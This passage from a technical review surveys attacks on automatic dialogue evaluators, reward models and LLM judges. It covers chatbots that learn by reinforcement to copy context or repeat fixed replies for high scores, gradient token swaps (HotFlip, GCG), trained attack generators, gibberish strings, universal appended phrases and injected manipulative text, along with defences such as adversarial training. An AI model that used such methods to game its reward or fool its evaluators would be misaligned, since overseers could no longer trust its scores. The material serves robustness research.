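For every combination of evaluator and dataset, Deriu and colleagues did ten runs of 7,500 updates each and kept the run with the highest score.

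The chatbot typically ended up either copying parts of the context, sometimes changing "you" to "I"; giving the same reply to everything; or filling a template with words from the context, such as "i'm not sure if i'd like to" followed by the copied words. In one run, the share of identical replies rose from 0% to 94% while the average score rose from 0.78 to 0.92.

The tests covered six scores on three datasets. Three scores come from USR: a retrieval score for telling true replies from random ones, a score for how predictable the reply's words are, and a full score that combines the two. The other three come from MAUDE, an evaluator for live conversations; ATT, which is meant to tell human replies from machine-written ones; and Blenderbot's own language model. The table shows four of the six scores.

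| Dataset and evaluator | Human replies | Habit the chatbot learned | Plain copy of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DailyDialog** | | | |
| USR retrieval | 0.928 | 0.998 (copying) | 0.998 |
| USR full | 7.904 | 7.091 (template) | 9.429 |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.985 (fixed reply) | 0.921 |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.435 (fixed reply) | 0.0002 |
| **Empathetic Dialogues** | | | |
| USR retrieval | 0.891 | 0.994 (copying) | 0.996 |
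| USR full | 7.611 | 7.240 (template) | 9.617 |
| MAUDE | 0.942 | 0.976 (fixed reply) | 0.935 |
| ATT | 0.120 | 0.731 (fixed reply) | 0.054 |
| **PersonaChat** | | | |
| USR retrieval | 0.927 | 0.977 (fixed reply) | 0.925 |
| USR full | 7.512 | 7.542 (copying) | 8.933 |
| MAUDE | 0.951 | 0.933 (fixed reply) | 0.898 |
| ATT | 0.0024 | 0.813 (fixed reply) | 0.0001 |

The learned habit scored higher than the human replies in 15 of the 18 combinations. On DailyDialog, the reply MAUDE scored highest was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?", which averaged 0.985 whatever the conversation was about. USR's retrieval score gave copies almost the maximum score on DailyDialog, as the formula predicts for a well-trained network. But it also gave one fixed reply an average of 0.977 on PersonaChat, almost twice the maximum of 0.5 for an ideal network.

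The three exceptions were the two templates against USR's full score and the fixed reply against MAUDE on PersonaChat. These exceptions do little to show that the evaluators are robust. The table's figures are for simplified versions of the habits, which Deriu and colleagues extracted from the chatbot's output. The trained chatbot itself beat the human replies in two of the three cases, averaging 8.67 on USR's full score for Empathetic Dialogues and 0.98 on MAUDE for PersonaChat. In the third, USR's full score on DailyDialog, it averaged 7.65 against 7.904 for humans. But a plain copy of the context scored 9.429 there, so the evaluator had a worse weakness that the chatbot had failed to find. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily find the best way to raise the score, so resisting one such attack is weak evidence of robustness.

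The human baseline has a problem on two datasets, DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues. In the full results, a system called BERT-Rank has the same scores as the human replies on five of the six measures and nearly the same score on the sixth, although crowdworkers rated the two differently on both datasets. BERT-Rank may have chosen its replies from a list that contained the human ones, or someone may have copied a row by mistake. The main result doesn't depend on these rows. On PersonaChat, where no system's scores match the human ones, the learned habit beat humans on five of the six measures. It also beat the original Blenderbot in 17 of the 18 combinations.

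Nobody rated the learned replies. Most are clearly bad as answers to everything, but on Empathetic Dialogues, where people describe emotional experiences, the fixed reply that exploited Blenderbot's language model says sorry and asks what happened, which would suit many of the sadder stories.

USR's retrieval and full scores agreed best with human ratings, with Spearman correlations of 0.52 to 0.61, but in five of their six tests they rated copied context above the human replies. ATT was the only evaluator that copying never fooled, but its correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.39. A developer who chose by correlation would therefore have picked an evaluator that copying the context can fool.

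### An evaluator trained by attack and defence

ATT's scores are surprising because its developers had trained it to withstand this sort of attack. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, started with a network that could already distinguish human replies from those of the chatbot DialoGPT. In each round, they used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write replies that the network classified as human, then trained the network on those replies until it classified them as machine-written.

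This differs from simply training two networks against each other in two ways. The generator restarted from its original state every round, because once it had learned to write gibberish, it was hard to bring back to fluent English. The evaluator also trained on the attacks from all earlier rounds so that it would not forget them. Without these precautions, the evaluator learned to stop the latest attack but dropped below 50% accuracy on some older ones. With them, after about 30 rounds, accuracy stayed above 75% on all the attacks so far.

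The rounds helped against most opponents. When the evaluator had to pick the human reply from a pair, its accuracy rose from 52% to 85% on the most difficult of the trained generators and from 46% to 63% on varied replies from GPT-3, which it had never seen. The evaluator already resisted copying before the rounds, when it picked the human reply over a repeated turn 97.7% of the time, compared with 96.7% afterward. This resistance probably comes from its original training data, in which the human and machine replies answered the same contexts. Both were therefore on topic, so overlap with the context did not show which reply was human.

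ATT nevertheless gave an average of 0.435 on DailyDialog to a string of exclamations, asterisks and mild swearing, against 0.0006 for human replies. The 0.0006 looks absurd by itself, but the training does not fix the general level of the scores. It minimises

−Σ log( e^h / (e^h + e^m) )

where h and m are the network's raw outputs for the human and the machine reply to the same context. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so the network is free to give all replies to a context low scores. The order of the scores is what counts, and on average ATT put the nonsense far above the human replies to the same conversations.

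The test by Gao and colleagues could not have revealed this because its outside opponents, GPT-3 and a program that repeated earlier turns, had not been trained to exploit ATT. Deriu and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished evaluator, starting from a different chatbot and using conversations from different sources than the Reddit threads ATT was trained on. ATT's early rounds had included plenty of gibberish, but evidently not the kind this attacker produced.

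### Irrelevant replies that share the context's words

People can easily spot copies and gibberish. Sai and colleagues wanted to know whether evaluators could recognise fluent replies that only sounded relevant. They extended the DailyDialog dataset into DailyDialog++, which has five good replies for each of about 19,000 contexts. For 11,429 of the contexts, annotators also wrote five irrelevant replies using words from the conversation or words related to them. In a conversation where someone boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, one irrelevant reply tells the other person to "push up the window and look out for a minute".

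Evaluators trained on random replies had to separate good replies from irrelevant ones, with equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. DEB's accuracy was 88% when the irrelevant replies were random and 67% when people had written them to overlap with the context. RUBER-Large, an older recurrent-network design, fell from 82% to 69%. DEB still accepted 88% of the good replies, but it also accepted 54% of the irrelevant ones people had written, which accounts for its whole drop in accuracy.

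More training of the same kind hardly helped with overlapping replies. Training on hundreds of millions of Reddit examples raised the accuracy of the language model inside DEB from 73% to 84% on random replies, but only from 58% to 60% on overlapping ones. This fits the argument from the formula, since more random replies make the network better at recognizing random replies, which is a different task from judging overlapping ones.

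Training on different examples helped a great deal. Adding the overlapping replies for 100 contexts to DEB's training raised the share of such replies it rejected from 46% to 71%. When DEB was trained on all the overlapping replies together with the random ones, its accuracy was 93% on overlapping replies and 89% on random ones. Training RUBER-Large only on overlapping replies raised its accuracy on them to 90% but cut its accuracy on random replies to 64%.

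The 93% may be inflated. The same group of annotators wrote the training and test replies. Their irrelevant replies also averaged 13.8 words, compared with 10.1 for the good ones, so an evaluator could gain some accuracy by rejecting long replies. A useful further test of the retrained DEB would use overlapping replies from other writers, with good and irrelevant replies matched in length.

Sai and colleagues also altered good replies by fixed rules, as in the ADEM tests. DEB accepted 88% of the original replies, 60% with the words reversed and 69% with the words jumbled. RUBER's acceptance rate fell only slightly, from 78% to 71% and 72%. Random replies are as grammatical as true ones, so a network can learn to tell them apart without learning to penalise bad grammar.

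### Different training, different weaknesses

Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, compared evaluators with very different training. DialogRPT learned from Reddit which replies attract votes and discussion, and how to tell human replies from random ones. Pang-C uses a language model tuned on DailyDialog and scores a reply by its probability given the context. The table gives their error rates on DailyDialog, the share of altered replies that the evaluator did not score clearly below the original.

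| Alteration | DialogRPT | Pang-C |
|---|---|---|
| Other speaker's last answer repeated before the reply | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Words or phrases repeated | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Reply made to contradict the conversation | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Reply replaced with a dull one | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Reply replaced with a random or later one | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Pang-C almost always penalised repetition, while DialogRPT almost never did. Pang-C did worse with dull replies, probably because it gives high scores to likely replies, and stock phrases such as "I don't have a good answer to that" are common after all sorts of messages. Scoring by probability does not always protect against copying. Blenderbot's language model also scores replies this way, and it rated copies of the context above human replies on all three datasets that Deriu and colleagues used.

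These rates have a margin of error. Khalid and Lee checked 250 of the automatically altered conversations by hand and found that the alteration had worked as planned in 84%, so an evaluator could be marked wrong on some of the rest without having made a mistake. Each rate also comes from only 100 conversations. Neither problem could account for the gap between 0.98 and 0.01.

A low error rate can be misleading. Another of their evaluators, which predicts user satisfaction in task-oriented conversations such as hotel bookings, gave almost every conversation the same score. So its error rate was close to 1 for most alterations, but 0.01 when the altered reply meant the same as the original and deserved the same score.

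### Good replies that score badly

All these attacks look for bad replies that score well. Looking for good replies that score badly requires good replies to a particular conversation. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write them. Their method, AdvEval, can look for both kinds of reply and needs only the scores from the evaluator it attacks.

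Google's PaLM-2 writes candidate responses, and PaLM-2 also stands in for the human judge, rating each response eight times from 0 to 100. AdvEval averages the ratings and, when searching for good replies that the target underrates, calculates

α × (PaLM-2's rating) − (target's score)

where α sets how much PaLM-2's opinion counts. For bad replies that the target overrates, the sign is reversed. With α = 1 and both scores out of 100, a reply that PaLM-2 rates 90 and the target 30 gets 60. The ten best attempts so far go back into PaLM-2's prompt with their results, and it tries to improve on them. An attack succeeds if PaLM-2's rating is clearly high or clearly low and the target's score differs from it by more than a set margin.

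On 100 DailyDialog conversations, AdvEval found a good reply that the evaluator UniEval underrated in 95% of cases and a bad one that it overrated in 96%. The averages across all evaluators were 92% and 94%. Fixed rules were much less effective. Jumbling the words produced an overrated reply in 31% of cases, and negating the previous turn produced one in 44%. An evaluator can therefore pass most perturbation tests and still fail almost every time against an adaptive attacker.

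AdvEval also allows a direct comparison. It found underrated good replies in 91% of cases on average for the three evaluators that use a reference response, and in 93% for the seven that do not. On PersonaChat the figures were 85% and 77%. Reference-free evaluators thus had no consistent advantage, even though they are supposed to avoid underrating good replies with unexpected wording. Chen and colleagues did not report overrated replies for the evaluators with references, reasoning that any change to the reply would lower its score. But overrating matters more in a competition, and a change can raise the score given by ADEM, which uses a reference.

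The method's weak point is that PaLM-2 both generates the replies and rates their quality. If PaLM-2 rates one of its own poor replies highly and the target evaluator correctly scores it low, AdvEval counts a success. Chen and colleagues checked some results by hand and concluded that PaLM-2's ratings were generally correct, but the success rates still measure disagreement with PaLM-2, not directly with people.

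### Twenty altered replies

*Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) compares purpose-built evaluators with LLM judges on the same set of altered replies. Among the purpose-built evaluators is UniEval, a network of about 800 million parameters that judges a reply by answering yes/no questions about it. The LLM judges were Llama 2, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, each prompted to give scores from 1 to 5.

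The benchmark has 20 replies for each conversation, of four types:

- Three put a speaker tag ("teacher:", "agent:" or "user:") in front of the human reply. In an earlier competition on writing teachers' replies, the first of these had raised DialogRPT's scores.
- Seven are fixed replies, among them "Hello", "I will do" and "fantastic! how are you?"
- Seven damage the human reply, for example by reversing its words, removing its punctuation or keeping only its nouns.
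- Three repeat the context: the previous turn alone, the previous turn followed by the human reply, or a fact that the speakers had been given to discuss.

The last of these can be used only on Topical-Chat, where the speakers discuss such facts, so each of the 100 DailyDialog conversations has 19 altered replies. The table shows how often the alterations succeeded on DailyDialog. The correlation is Kendall's, which depends on how many pairs of replies the evaluator ranks in the same order as people do.

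| Evaluator | Correlation with people | Speaker tags | Fixed replies | Damaged replies | Repeated context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% | 23% |
| Llama 2, single score | 0.42 | 32% | 10% | 11% | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5, single score | 0.51 | 11% | 4% | 6% | 48% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted score | 0.49 | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, single score | 0.56 | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% | 10% |
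| GPT-4o, weighted score | 0.53 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 3% |

The paper's text defines the success rate as the share of cases in which the human reply scores higher, so that 1 means perfect robustness. But lower numbers are better in its tables and its discussion of the results. The percentages above are therefore the evaluator's failure rates.

UniEval resisted every type of reply except repeated context, which scored at least as high as the human reply 76% of the time. This weakness strongly affects UniEval's 23% average, which weights the four types equally even though repeated context accounts for only two of the 19 replies. If every reply counted equally, the average would be about 12%.

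On Topical-Chat, repeated context succeeded against UniEval only 4% of the time. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that longer replies make copies easier to recognise, and human replies average 23 tokens on Topical-Chat, compared with 8 on DailyDialog. But UniEval's training examples also came from Topical-Chat, and its prompts needed changes for DailyDialog, so the test can't separate these causes.

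GPT-4o was much harder to fool with repeated context than the other judges. The prompt's criterion of relevant replies without "needless repetition" probably helped, but the other judges had the same criterion and failed 30–48% of the time, so the difference must come largely from the model. GPT-4o also scored "fantastic! how are you?" at least as high as the human reply in only 2% of conversations. ADEM scored it higher than the human reply in 87%, though it was tested on tweets.

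### Why ties matter

GPT-4o's average failure rate on DailyDialog fell from 10% to 3% when Vasselli and colleagues changed only the way of reading its answer. In the simpler method the judge writes a whole number from 1 to 5. In the weighted method, the score is

Σ P(v) × v

where P(v) is the probability the model gives to writing the number v. Suppose that for the human reply the model would write 4 with probability 0.7 and 5 with probability 0.3, and for the same reply with a tag it would write 4 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. The single score will usually be 4 for both. The weighted scores are 4.3 and 3.8, which puts them in the right order.

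An alteration fails only if the human reply scores higher, so a tie counts as a success. With single scores, the "agent:" tag succeeded against GPT-4o in 42% of conversations and "user:" in 39%. With weighted scores, the average success rate over all three tags was 3%, so most of those successes must have been ties.

How much a tie matters depends on how the scores are used. A program that picks the best of several replies can't choose between two with the same score, and may pick the damaged one. But some altered replies hardly deserve a lower score. Removing punctuation succeeded against GPT-4o in 19% of cases with single scores, and the raters in the ADEM tests hardly minded missing punctuation. Part of the measured weakness may therefore come from reasonably giving a reply the same score with or without its full stop.

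The weighted version of GPT-4o correlated slightly less well with human ratings than the single-score version on both datasets. A developer who looked only at correlation would have chosen the single-score version, which failed three times as often on DailyDialog.

These alterations also follow fixed rules, and nobody searched for replies that GPT-4o specifically overrates. The 3% failure rate on this known list therefore doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. Researchers have found optimised phrases that mislead other LLM judges.

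### Outside dialogue

Tests on related tasks suggest that not every LLM judge shares GPT-4o's resistance. In Šindelář and Bojar (2025), *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, judges rated answers to questions about a given text from 0 to 100. The organisers then damaged the items by shuffling the words of the answer or swapping the text for an unrelated one. Nearly all the damaged items should have scored close to 0.

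| Judge | Original items | Damaged items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 83 | 33 |
| Mistral-7b | 62 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66 | 13 |

Šindelář and Bojar pooled the two kinds of damage, so the averages don't show how much of the drop is due to shuffling alone. Mistral did badly either way, since it gave full marks to roughly half of the damaged items. Its ratings averaged 55 with a standard deviation close to 50 points, about as large as it can be on this scale, which means that it gave nearly everything either 0 or 100. These were small models even in 2025, and Šindelář and Bojar noticed that judges asked for a number from 0 to 100 often used only the two ends. Their own GPT-4.1-nano judge, which reacted most strongly to the damage, used a scale from 0 to 5 with a description of each score.

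Reference-free evaluators of grammar correction can also be exploited. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes systems designed to exploit four such metrics, and all four scored these systems above the leading correction systems. The paper suggests combining several metrics and checking more carefully that a corrected sentence keeps the writer's meaning.

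## Do such attacks work on reward models and LLM judges, and what reduces them?

Reward models and LLM judges are far larger than ADEM and much better at telling good responses from bad ones, but attackers can still find bad text that gets high scores. Many of the most successful attacks use only the model's scores, not its gradient. Training a reward model on attacked text and asking a judge to compare two responses instead of scoring one both clearly help, but neither stops every attack.

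### How a gradient chooses words

ADEM's gradient is the same for every reply to a conversation. A typical reward model is a language model that reads the conversation and the reply together, so each word affects how the model processes the others. Its gradient therefore changes with every edit to the reply.

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues introduced in *HotFlip* (2017), deals with this by editing the text itself and recomputing the gradient as it goes. Against a reward model, it works like this:

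1. Run the network once, then use backpropagation to get the gradient g for the embedding at each position in the response.
2. For every position and every token in the vocabulary, estimate the effect of a swap as g · (new token's embedding − old token's embedding).
3. Make a shortlist of the swaps with the highest estimates, and run the network on each to get its real score.
4. Keep the best version and return to step 1.

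With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 100-token response allows 12.8 million single-token swaps. Scoring them all would take 12.8 million forward passes through the network, while estimating their scores takes one forward pass, one backward pass and some multiplication.

Each estimate assumes that the score changes linearly. This is exactly true of ADEM's score as a function of the response's embedding, but only approximately true of a reward model's score, and only for small changes. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number x, the attacker may change one token, and the score is 5 − 4(x² − 1)², the non-linear formula used earlier. The current token is at x = 0.5, where the score is 2.75 and the slope is 6.

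| New token | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.40 | +2.11 |
| 1.6 | +6.60 | −7.48 |
| −1 | −9.00 | +2.25 |

The token at 1.6 has the best estimate but would ruin the score. An attacker with a shortlist of two would discover this when rescoring and choose the token at 0.9. The token at −1 is the best of the three, but its estimate is too low to reach the shortlist. Rescoring can therefore correct only estimates that are too high.

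Attackers usually use beam search, which keeps several promising versions after each round instead of one, because the best first swap may not be part of the best combination of swaps.

Ebrahimi and colleagues originally used HotFlip to change letters in news stories. Changing about 4% of the characters was enough to make a network assign the wrong topic, while people's accuracy on the altered stories fell by less than two percentage points. Swapping whole words was harder because they allowed only swaps likely to preserve the meaning. They could fool a network on just 2% of the film reviews it had classified correctly. Someone who wants a bad response to score highly doesn't need that restriction, because the response can become nonsense and still be bad.

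### Gradient swaps against other edits

Tamber and colleagues compared gradient swaps with two kinds of edit that need no gradient. Their main reward model had 3 billion parameters. They took 100 prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2, using only prompts for which every reward model tested had originally ranked the responses correctly. Each prompt had one chosen response and three rejected ones, and they edited every rejected response until it outscored the chosen one.

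The random edits inserted, deleted or swapped characters, or duplicated, deleted or swapped words. The gradient-based swaps used HotFlip. For the language-model swaps, ModernBERT proposed words that fitted the surrounding text. All three attacks scored 256 candidates at each step, kept the best 16 and continued for up to 512 steps. A shorter search would have succeeded less often. Because the attacks differed only in how they proposed edits, comparing them is a fairly direct test of how much the gradient helps.

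The table also includes two networks that rank documents for a search query. A retriever embeds the query and the document separately and compares the embeddings, while a reranker processes both together. The numbers in brackets are the average number of edits, with each failure counted as 512.

| Target | Random edits | Gradient swaps | Language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
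| Reranker | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) |
| Retriever | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) |

On the reward model, the gradient was barely better than random typing errors. Among successful attacks, gradient attacks needed about 73 edits on average, random edits 68 and language-model swaps 45. On the retriever, gradient swaps needed less than half as many edits as any alternative. The retriever is the most like ADEM, because it encodes the text separately and then applies a simple formula. It was also by far the smallest of the three networks, so we can't tell which difference mattered. But the gradient's straight-line estimates may well be less accurate for a large network that reads everything together.

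The 99.3% for language-model swaps may be too high, because the comparison assumes that an edited response is still worse than the chosen one, and nobody checked this. The assumption is safe for edits that produce gibberish, but fluent swaps can improve a response. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected response gives instructions for building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps, its later steps advise making the generator "almost useless" and call racist content illegal. The result is still a poor answer, but it deserves a somewhat higher score.

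Larger or more accurate reward models weren't reliably safer. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. Gradient swaps succeeded in 86% of cases on the 1-billion-parameter model, 68% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 88% on the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Training on attacked text

Reward models normally learn from pairs of responses, with a loss that falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. Adversarial training adds attacked text to this process. Tamber and colleagues compared five versions:

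- Random-edit training and HotFlip training make one edit to each response and penalise the network if its score rises. The penalty is w × max(0, s′ − s)², where s and s′ are the scores before and after the edit and w sets the strength. An edit that raises the score from 1.2 to 1.5 costs 0.09w, and one that lowers it costs nothing.
- Injection training applies the same penalty after inserting an unrelated sentence.
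- PGD, or projected gradient descent, moves the embeddings of all the tokens a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the network to rank the responses correctly anyway. The new embeddings don't have to match real tokens, so PGD avoids the problem of getting back to text.
- Paraphrase training penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase.

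They also combined all of these except paraphrasing, which helped least. The table gives the attacks' success rates against the 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium training strength. Unlike the other attacks, inserting a sentence adds unrelated text to the chosen response, and it succeeds if the score increases at all. Accuracy is the average on two benchmarks of ordinary responses.

| Training | Random edits | Gradient swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
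|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

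HotFlip training protected against random edits almost as well as training on random edits did. The gap was larger against HotFlip edits, where HotFlip training worked better, so the gradient seems to provide more useful training examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the same in 2017, when training on gradient-guided letter changes cut their attack's success rate from 98% to 69% and training on random changes cut it only to 96%.

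None of the training changed the success rate of language-model swaps much, although combined training raised the average number of edits they needed from 49 to 83. Protection also transferred poorly between edits and insertions. Only injection training protected much against inserted sentences, and the strongest PGD training raised their success rate from 2.3% to 4.0%. A developer who tested only the attack used in training would therefore overestimate the protection.

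With a much larger penalty, HotFlip training alone reduced attack success further than combined training did. Gradient swaps succeeded 42.0% of the time, random edits 30.3% and language-model swaps 89.7%. Accuracy was 62.8%, about the same as with combined training. Tamber and colleagues do not report attack results for a stronger combined version of this model.

Tamber and colleagues tested whether a more robust reward model produces a better chatbot. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had received either ordinary or combined training. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model won 46.3% of the comparisons and lost 42.6%. With a stronger penalty, it won 46.1%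 and lost 39.9%. It also drifted less during training.

These gains are statistically significant but small, and they depend on an LLM judge, which may have its own weaknesses. Better accuracy may explain part of the gains, because the reward model with medium-strength adversarial training scored 67.8% on the benchmarks, compared with 66.9% after ordinary training. But a version with stronger adversarial training scored only 67.1% and produced an equally good chatbot, which suggests that robustness also contributed.

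### Generators that learn to attack

Instead of editing existing responses, Bukharin and colleagues used a generator that writes new ones. They trained it to find responses that one reward model overrates, with a second reward model as a check. With both sets of scores rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the generator's reward was

R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above a threshold

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score and λ is between 8 and 12. The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Below it, the generator gets R₁ minus a large constant, so it has to reach the threshold first.

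Suppose λ is 10. A response that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21.5. One that scores 3 on the target and 1 on the second model gets −7, although its target score is higher. The reward therefore favors responses that score very low on the second model, provided they still score above average on the target. Without this threshold, the attack never worked in a simulated test, presumably because the generator could get high rewards for responses that both models scored low.

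| Target | Parameters | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The columns show how often each judge agreed that the target had preferred the worse of two responses. Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method. For attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 83% according to people but 24% according to Llama. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool LLM judges.

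Each model had a different weakness, and attacks on one rarely worked on another. The Skywork model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, as many reference-free dialogue evaluators do. The 70-billion-parameter model overrated long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model overrated responses without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks for training. They paired about 1,000 of them with ordinary responses, marked the attacks as rejected, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Chatbots trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole process, including the attacks, took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 attacks made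 the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

Their own attack failed after two rounds, which is weak evidence of general robustness. ATT too resisted the generators it was trained against, but a new attacker then beat it easily. The method can also miss responses that fool both reward models.

A generator doesn't need the second model if something else moves its output away from ordinary language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* puts a fixed scrambling step between the generator and the target. The generator writes a normal response, a program replaces each token with another according to a fixed random table, and the target scores the gibberish. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator to raise that score. Since scrambling makes even a sensible response meaningless, the search starts among meaningless strings.

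The attack targeted Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Answers from GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average, and random tokens scored −3.4. The generator's strings scored 43.8, and all 800 beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. These high scores are certainly errors, because nobody could mistake the strings for good answers.

### The lowest scores as well as the highest

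These attacks all search for bad text that scores highly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring text. It uses ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This requires no gradient because there are only 128,000 to 256,000 possible answers.

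The highest-scoring answers were mostly reasonable, with "love" first for one model and "freedom" for another. The lowest-scoring included slurs, words for violence and fragments of computer code, but also ordinary names for groups of people, such as "homosexuals". A low score isn't always a mistake, as with code, so Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million human choices between pairs of topics from a website. People ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 topics, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The website's users may not be representative, but the gap is large. The researchers suggest that such terms occur too often in the rejected, unsafe responses from which reward models learn.

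For longer answers, they used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a later relative of HotFlip, to search for both high-scoring and low-scoring strings. On one 2-billion-parameter model, single-token scores had ranged from −9.6 to 4.6. For a similar question without the one-word limit, GCG found strings that scored −17.0 and 9.7. The highest-scoring strings were often ungrammatical and full of emoji, and the lowest-scoring were mostly broken code.

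In ADEM, the lowest-scoring direction is exactly opposite to the highest. The reward models lacked this symmetry: most tokens had similar low scores, a few scored much higher, and some answers scored well both when asked for the best thing ever and when asked for the worst. An auditor therefore has to search for underrated text separately from overrated text. The gradient search for low scores was less informative than the exhaustive search because it mostly found strings that deserved their scores.

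### One phrase for every reply

A fixed piece of text can raise an LLM judge's score in almost any conversation, as "fantastic! how are you?" did with ADEM. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for a short phrase that would do this when added to the end of a reply. They attacked FlanT5, a judge with 3 billion parameters, using TopicalChat, a set of 60 conversations with six machine-written replies each.

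They used a greedy search. They appended each word from an English word list to 24 replies, kept the word that raised the average score most, and added more words the same way, up to four in total. This needs no gradient, but it uses probability-weighted scores instead of whole numbers.

The four-word phrase raised FlanT5's average score for overall quality from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5 on conversations that the search had not used. It could move nearly any reply to first place among the six replies to its conversation, improving the average rank from 3.5 to 1.07.

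Raina and colleagues then tried the phrase on other judges, without any further search.

| Judge | No phrase | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 | 2.93 | 3.61 | 4.12 | 4.42 | 4.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.57 | 3.14 | 3.13 | 3.61 | 2.36 |
| Llama 2 | 2.32 | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.40 | 3.09 |
| Mistral | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

The phrase worked on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, though the fourth word made it less effective, probably because that word was too specific to FlanT5. The phrase hardly changed Mistral's scores. For this dataset, the paper's introduction exaggerates in saying that such phrases make these judges return the maximum score whatever the text. But an attacker doesn't need the maximum score, since with three words the attacked reply almost always ranked first on Llama 2 with an average score of only 3.40.

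A phrase for continuity (how well a reply follows from the conversation) transferred better. Its first word alone raised Mistral's average from 2.01 to 3.30 and GPT-3.5's from 3.02 to 4.85. The paper also prints the GPT-3.5 figures as FlanT5's. They probably belong to GPT-3.5, the only model that gave whole-number scores, because each figure is a possible average of 48 such scores.

Those judges date from 2023, but attacks on judges often succeed in newer studies too. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several attacks that insert instructions or other manipulative text into the material being judged. They succeeded about 74% of the time against a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and 72% against one with 27 billion, so size made little difference between the two Gemma models. Against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are also old models now,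 the attacks succeeded 25% to 46% of the time. The wording of the judge's own instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 15 attacks on 12 models in which changing the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

### Comparing two replies instead of scoring one

Raina and colleagues also had FlanT5 choose the better of two replies. A judge may favour whichever reply comes first, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged:

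p = ½ [P(first wins | x, y) + P(second wins | y, x)]

where p is the probability that reply x beats reply y. They searched for a new phrase to raise p. On TopicalChat, the best four words raised it only from 50% to 54%, and the attacked reply's average rank only improved from 3.5 to 3.16.

One possible reason is that averaging over both orders gives the attacker conflicting aims. The same phrase must make the judge answer "A" when the attacked reply comes first and "B" when it comes second. Raina and colleagues tested this on summaries by always putting the attacked one in the same position. The attack improved slightly at most, so the conflict can't be the main reason. They also suggest that a phrase has to work against many different competing texts, while in single scoring it only has to raise one score. The reason remains unclear, and their greedy search may be bad at finding phrases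 for comparisons. On summaries, adding a second word sometimes made the phrase less effective than no phrase at all.

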